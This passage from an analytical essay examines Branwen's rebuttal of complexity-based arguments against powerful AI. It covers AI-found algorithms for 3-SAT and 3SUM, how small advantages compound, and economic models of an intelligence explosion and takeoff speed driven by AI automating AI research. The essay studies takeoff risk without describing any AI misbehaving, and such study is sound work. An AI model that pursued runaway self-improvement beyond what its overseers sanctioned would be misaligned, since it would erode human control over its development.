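The algorithm gets round this by replacing B in the second clause with a mixture, (1 − T) × B + T × C, where true counts as 1, false counts as 0, and T is an adjustable number. For each of the eight settings, it scores every clause and multiplies the scores, then adds up the eight products. At T = 0 the formula is the original one, and a clause scores 1 if satisfied and 0 if not, so the total is the number of solutions. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on C, so the formula splits into a part with three solutions and a part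 with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes with T along a straight line with a slope of −2, so at T = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5.

For a large formula the line becomes a curve. The algorithm calculates points and slopes on the curve at values of T where the formula almost splits into small groups, then works back to T = 0. Most of the difficulty in the proof is keeping the total amount of computation below 2ⁿ. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, described in an appendix, that combines small tables of numbers along a network.

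Neither method will ever help anyone solve a real formula. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's parameters to calculate when each one stops being an exhaustive search. The method in the appendix tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The method in the main text does the same on inputs with fewer than 2 to the power of ten billion letters. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per letter, OpenAI's proof guarantees a saving over exhaustive search only when the formula's size takes over a billion binary digits to write down.

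Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem, and tuning won't solve it. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) reduced the input size at which the algorithm starts to beat the best existing methods, but for general 3-SAT the estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) letters. Majdoddin also calculated that no algorithm built on the same plan could beat those methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ letters, whatever its constants.

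A similar conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, was also disproved in 2026. Theorists had believed that no algorithm could solve it in time n to a fixed power below 2. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found one that takes about n to the power of 1.9992 for integers that aren't too large, according to *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026). Ignoring constants, their algorithm is twice as fast as an n² method when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

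Branwen rightly allowed for the possibility that conjectures like these would fail. A critic who said in September 2026 that no AI could ever solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time would have been wrong by the end of October. The critic's practical predictions would have been unaffected, though, because an asymptotic gain can be worthless at every problem size that matters. Much of the theory also survives. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many results based on the ETH still hold in slightly weaker form under a 1990 conjecture that rules out running times such as 2 to the power of n⁰·⁹⁹ for 3-SAT. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many letters.

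How the refutation was found is better evidence for Branwen's argument than the algorithm is. Searching for proofs is hard in general, and specialists had known about this question since 1999. The models that answered it were still subject to the complexity of proof search, but they were better at this instance of it, which is all that Aaronson's remark requires.

### When small advantages add up

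Premise 4 is that slightly better performance brings only slightly larger rewards. Branwen replies that this is often false in competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a lot by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes. If a firm has revenue of $100 million and profit of $3 million, saving $1.5 million raises its profit by half. The gain lasts until its rivals find the same savings and competition forces them all to pass much of the money on to customers.

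Some tasks also limit how much a better agent can gain. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against a perfect player. If a firm's routes are already within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a superintelligence can shorten them by at most 0.05%. The success of approximate methods helps Branwen against premise 1, but it also leaves less for a better agent to gain on some tasks.

Compound growth is a counterexample to premise 5, which says that small rewards stay small in the long run. A fund of $10 billion that grows by 7% a year reaches $76 billion after 30 years, and one that grows by 8% reaches $101 billion. Branwen adds that many achievements depend on a long series of steps, any of which can go wrong. Someone with a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step completes a hundred steps 13% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% raises this to 37%.

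Branwen's worked example is a chess match between Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, and Komodo, probably the strongest engine of 2016, with a rating of 3358. When two players' ratings differ by D, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). For a gap of 476 points, this is about 0.94, which Branwen treats as a 94% chance of winning each game. Komodo would then win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches, because Carlsen would need to win at least three games to take the match.

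But an expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the probability of winning. Komodo could also score 0.94 by winning 88% of its games and drawing the other 12%. This strengthens Branwen's conclusion about the match, because Komodo would then never lose a game. It would fail to win the match only if all five games were drawn, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

The ratings are a bigger problem. Human ratings come from games against other people, while engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines, but it would change the prediction for Komodo against Carlsen. The 476-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much stronger Komodo was. If the true gap were 300 points, Komodo's expected score would be 0.85, and on Branwen's method it would win about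 97% of matches. The conclusion still holds, but the ratings don't justify a figure as precise as 99.8%.

A gap of 476 points is also more than a slight advantage. With a gap of 10 points and no draws, the stronger player wins only 53% of best-of-five matches, and needs a match of about 6,500 games to have a 99% chance of winning. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games needed. Branwen is right that repetition can make a player with a small edge almost certain to win, but an agent may not get that many attempts.

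But a single game can contain many attempts. Branwen cites a 2021 estimate that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with each move. If these losses simply added up, an opponent who made no mistakes would turn an even game into an almost certain win in about 40 moves.

Small advantages accumulate only under certain conditions. An advantage in chess doesn't compound from one game to the next, because each game starts from the same position, whereas an investor begins each year with last year's gains. An investor's edge may also shrink as the fund grows and other traders copy the strategy. One disaster can also wipe out many small gains. For example, a trader who beats the market by 1% a year but has a 5% chance each year of losing everything will probably be ruined within 14 years. Premise 5 is false as a general rule, but a critic could still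 be right about particular tasks.

### Is human intelligence a narrow range?

Branwen also argues that small differences between people can have large effects. Reaction times differ little between people, most can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, and brain scans show few clear differences. Yet intelligence helps determine who becomes rich or does cutting-edge research. On this view, a machine slightly above the human range could have an outsized effect.

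A Hacker News reader objected that similar scores on basic measures don't show that people have similar intelligence. People's achievements vary enormously, which suggests large differences in mental "software", the methods they have learned. Physicists after Newton had no more basic brain power than those before him, but they could solve problems their predecessors couldn't because they could learn his methods.

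The objection is a good one. We may learn as little about a person's intelligence from their reaction time as we do about a computer's programs from its clock speed. Even the gap between the digit spans is not obviously small, since seven is more than twice three. Branwen's example therefore doesn't show that a small difference in intelligence has large effects, because the difference may not be small.

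Even so, the examples from competition contradict premise 4. If methods matter more than basic brain power, an AI that invented better methods could get far ahead on ordinary hardware. But people might catch up by learning those methods, as physicists did with Newton's.

### Many copies of one mind

Premise 7 is that if each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference. This does not follow even for people, since one extra engineer would have no visible effect on a country's economy but ten million would.

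Branwen considers whole-brain emulation, in which engineers copy a human brain into software. The emulated mind would be no better at NP-hard problems than the original person, but its owners could copy it onto as much hardware as they had. Branwen uses Go to show the advantage of copying: producing one human world champion takes a pool of millions of children and at least 15 years of training, while copying AlphaZero takes only another computer. Branwen finds it implausible that people could run human-level minds on smartphones, perhaps more of them than there are humans, without radically changing society.

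Copies help much more with some tasks than others. A million copies solving an exponentially hard problem by exhaustive search can handle an input only about 20 units larger than a single copy can. But a million copies can treat a million patients or, with enough hardware, run a million separate AI research experiments. Copies will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies that agree on a diagnosis are weaker evidence than a thousand independent doctors who agree.

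The argument from numbers also depends on how much each copy costs to run. If running a human-level mind cost more than hiring a person, few employers would want copies. If it cost a few cents an hour, premise 7 would be false even if complexity kept every copy at human level.

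## Diminishing returns and the speed of takeoff

Naam's doubts about a fast takeoff rest on a small model. A team of people with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2. Creating a mind of intelligence I takes effort proportional to I to the power p, where p is the difficulty exponent, and each designer puts in effort proportional to its own intelligence. With p = 2, the team put in 2² = 4 units of effort. The AI is twice as intelligent as the team, so in the same time it can put in 8 units and build a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83. That successor builds one of 3.36, which builds one of 3.67. The sequence approaches 4 but never passes it. For any p, each generation's intelligence is 2 times the p-th root of the previous generation's.

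Naam's original post said that the AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, because he had mistakenly divided by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying by it. His updated post gives a gain of 40%, then one of 19%, and an overall doubling. Branwen still quotes the 70% figure, and objects that an AI could always copy itself and easily get a successor 100% as intelligent. This objection refutes the original figure but doesn't address the corrected model. Branwen partly saw this, and inferred from Baumbart's chart that Naam might mean shrinking gains from a fixed amount of computation.

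### How high is the ceiling?

In Naam's model, improvement stops when an AI can build nothing more intelligent than itself. This happens at an intelligence of 2^(p/(p−1)), which is 4 for p = 2, 8 for p = 1.5, 32 for p = 1.25 and 2,048 for p = 1.1. Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. But he measures intelligence relative to the whole team that built the first AI, so even a ceiling of 8 would mean an AI eight times as capable as that team. With p = 1.1, the AI would reach about 1,000 after 24 more generations. The model doesn't specify how long a generation takes, so those 24 could take two years or two centuries.

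Exponential difficulty doesn't guarantee a low ceiling either. The ceiling is 4, the same as for p = 2, if each extra unit of intelligence doubles the difficulty, but about 41 if each unit adds 10%. Both cases are exponential, so the complexity class alone doesn't determine where growth stops.

Branwen's best reply is that Naam holds resources fixed. One could equally say that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, and an AI that can get more computation can keep improving. If effort is proportional to intelligence times computing power, then with p = 2 the ceiling rises in proportion to computing power, so a thousand times as much hardware raises it from 4 to 4,000.

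Branwen also calls Naam's demand for "escape velocity" a straw man. The mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the singularity, never required endless growth. Improvement could stop at a level well above humans. Branwen's objection is right about ceilings but less fair to Naam, who was also disputing a claim about pace. Naam quotes Vinge's prediction that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". In Naam's model the gains shrink instead, which contradicts Vinge.

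Branwen compares animals by their number of neurons to show that diminishing returns can still have huge consequences. A fly has 250,000 neurons and a mouse has 71 million, but a mouse isn't 284 times as clever. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but it isn't 11 times as good at catching mice. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat, and have remade the planet. The sceptical worm in Branwen's parable wrongly assumes that small returns must have small consequences, and Naam's readers might make the same mistake.

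The comparison is good evidence against that inference but poor evidence about the speed of takeoff. No animal in the sequence designed the next one, so there was no feedback loop, and the sequence took hundreds of millions of years. Neuron counts also explain only part of human success. People had brains of roughly modern size long before they had farms or rockets, and the change in between came mostly from accumulated knowledge.

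### What happens if research accumulates

Naam's model omits that accumulation. In it, each AI designs its successor from scratch, so an AI at the ceiling spends all its effort producing a design it could have copied. The calculation below, which is neither Naam's nor Branwen's, changes only this assumption.

Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes a total of Iᵖ units of research effort, including earlier designers' work. With p = 2, the team has spent 4 units on the first AI. The AI adds 8, for a total of 12, so its successor has an intelligence of √12, or 3.46. The next three generations reach 5.09, 6.80 and 8.57. The second successor has already passed Naam's ceiling, and the gain per generation approaches 2.

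The general case takes one line of calculus. If an AI adds effort at a rate c × I, then the rate of change of Iᵖ is c × I, which gives

dI/dt = (c/p) × I^(2−p).

When p = 1, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to itself, so growth is exponential. When p = 2, the right-hand side is constant, so growth is linear. When p is below 1, the formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time.

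| Difficulty exponent p | Ceiling if each AI starts from scratch | Growth if research accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | explosive |
| 1 | none | exponential |
| 1.1 | 2,048 | tenth power of time |
| 1.5 | 8 | square of time |
| 2 | 4 | linear |
| 3 | 2.83 | square root of time |

So Naam's ceiling comes from assuming that earlier progress doesn't carry over. His scepticism about speed is much better supported, because with p = 2 even an AI that builds on all earlier progress improves only steadily. An explosion requires p below 1, which is stricter than in Naam's own model, where p = 1 is enough for a runaway.

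Real AI research lies between the two cases. Developers keep their code, data and methods, but they often train a new model from scratch, which takes computing power even when it needs no new ideas.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists who study takeoff use a version of the accumulation model. They usually work with the returns to research, r, which is the percentage by which AI capability or efficiency rises when cumulative research effort rises by 1%. In the simple case above, r = 1/p, so Naam's p = 2 means r = 0.5. Once AI has fully automated its own research, progress on fixed hardware can accelerate if r is above 1, but each doubling takes longer than the one before if r is below 1. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes the names "software singularity" and "software fizzle" for these outcomes and argues, much as Naam did, that each improvement will probably keep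 requiring more effort than the last.

The fuller model in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, defines r as λ divided by β, where λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their central estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in each. The estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1, at which progress would fizzle out.

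Chan and colleagues use averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. Less than two months later, the equation gives infinite quality, so it must stop being accurate before then.

A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that progress would less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

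Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reached a similar figure by a different method. He started from r = 3 and corrected it to about 1.7. He then allowed for returns worsening as software approaches physical limits, which he estimated were about ten tenfold improvements away. If r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, it drops below 1 after about four of them, so the acceleration would end once software had become roughly ten thousand times better.

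Davidson and Thomas Houlden put such guesses into a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). For each run, they drew r, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to physical limits at random from wide ranges. Progress accelerated in about 60% of runs. They estimated a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would happen in one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years would. These percentages reflect their assumptions, not measured frequencies.

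All the estimates of r have weaknesses, which could make them too high or too low. Most measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how much computing power each AI needs to run. Computing power grew rapidly over the period the data cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas may have needed bigger machines, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Counting published authors is also a crude way to measure research effort.

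### Computing power, experiments and time

An automated researcher still has to test its ideas. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power, then a million extra researchers on the same hardware will mostly be waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this through σ, which measures how easily labs can replace computing power with thinking. If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible. If it is below 1, scarce computing power holds back AI research, and an explosion would require returns so strong that human researchers could have started one without AI.

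Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of four AI labs between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate depended on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that if they must, the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an explosion. Labs can often extrapolate from small experiments to large models, but nobody knows how far such extrapolation will remain reliable.

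The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers use a lot of computing power and small gains when they use little. If most good ideas are like this, automated researchers on fixed hardware would find many methods they lacked the computing power to exploit.

Branwen's point about fixed resources also applies here. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if software feedback is too weak, AI could also improve chip designs, and eventually chip production. These routes avoid the fixed-hardware limit but are slower, because someone has to build the factories. Naam gave the example of Intel, which used its chips to design better ones but kept to a roughly constant doubling time. His example is a fair warning about hardware loops, although Intel's engineers did not work faster with each generation of chips, as AI researchers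 running on them would.

The time each generation takes also limits takeoff. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes how much AI improves in each cycle of the feedback loop from how long the cycle takes. Suppose each generation takes a fixed time, and p = 0.5 in the accumulation model. Successive generations then have intelligences of 2, 18, 882 and about 1.6 million. This growth is extremely fast, but intelligence never becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas in the continuous formula it does. Reaching infinity by a finite date would require the generations to shorten towards zero quickly enough.

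Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Ord thinks that although engineers may shorten this a great deal, some minimum will probably remain. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human labour, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. He also warns that observers can't confirm or rule out an explosion from returns over a limited period, because the outcome depends on how those returns change later. A fast takeoff could still be dangerous even with a minimum training time, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

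### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

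Writing more code does not necessarily speed up progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether AI speeds up research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability on an index that combines many tests. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year, which suggests returns of about 1 when computing power counts as an input. On these figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

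Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, because engineers judged their own productivity, but they also find that the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

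### Where the essay stands in the takeoff debate

Branwen's essay rebuts one argument against a fast takeoff but gives no argument for one. Its replies don't imply that r is above 1 or that experiments won't become a bottleneck. Branwen more or less accepts this, and concludes that anyone who wants to argue that computing resources limit AI needs a much more detailed analysis of how performance turns into capability and consequences. The work on r is an attempt at that analysis. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several factors whose values nobody knows precisely. Twelve years later, researchers have clearer terms for the factors in takeoff and rough ranges for a few of them.

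The complexity theorist who debated Branwen on Reddit accepted that AI could dominate humans but doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, because designing better minds might itself be one of the hard problems. If humans take 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, the theorist suggested, that AI might need 100 years to improve its own design by a factor of two, even with far more computing power. Branwen answered that AI research had been going well for a field about 60 years old. Progress since then supports Branwen on how hard it is to build capable AI, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for such an AI to design a better one.

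Sebastian Benthall made a more specific argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). He modelled an intelligent agent as a predictor that updates its beliefs on evidence, and argued that rewriting its own software can improve its predictions only so far. Further improvement requires more data or better hardware, so he thought policymakers should focus on access to those rather than on self-improving software. His argument avoids the mistakes Branwen criticizes because it concerns the agent's inputs and doesn't rely on a worst-case theorem. However, the limit constrains an AI that can't get more data or hardware much more than one whose owners are buying both as fast as they can.

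The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis's defenders have not given enough support for the sustained rapid growth they need. According to *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, one of his points is that exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in performance. Ord shows why such findings are hard to interpret. Progress in chess programs, for example, is roughly linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad's demand for better evidence is still reasonable, and it applies equally to people who assume that returns will stay high.

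In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thought self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, but he found one credible. Few participants in this debate now argue from complexity classes. MIRI's newsletter and the LessWrong contributor brought Branwen's case to readers already interested in AI risk, but it has had little visible influence on the economic work. The papers by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues both cite Good's 1965 paper, but neither cites Naam or Branwen.
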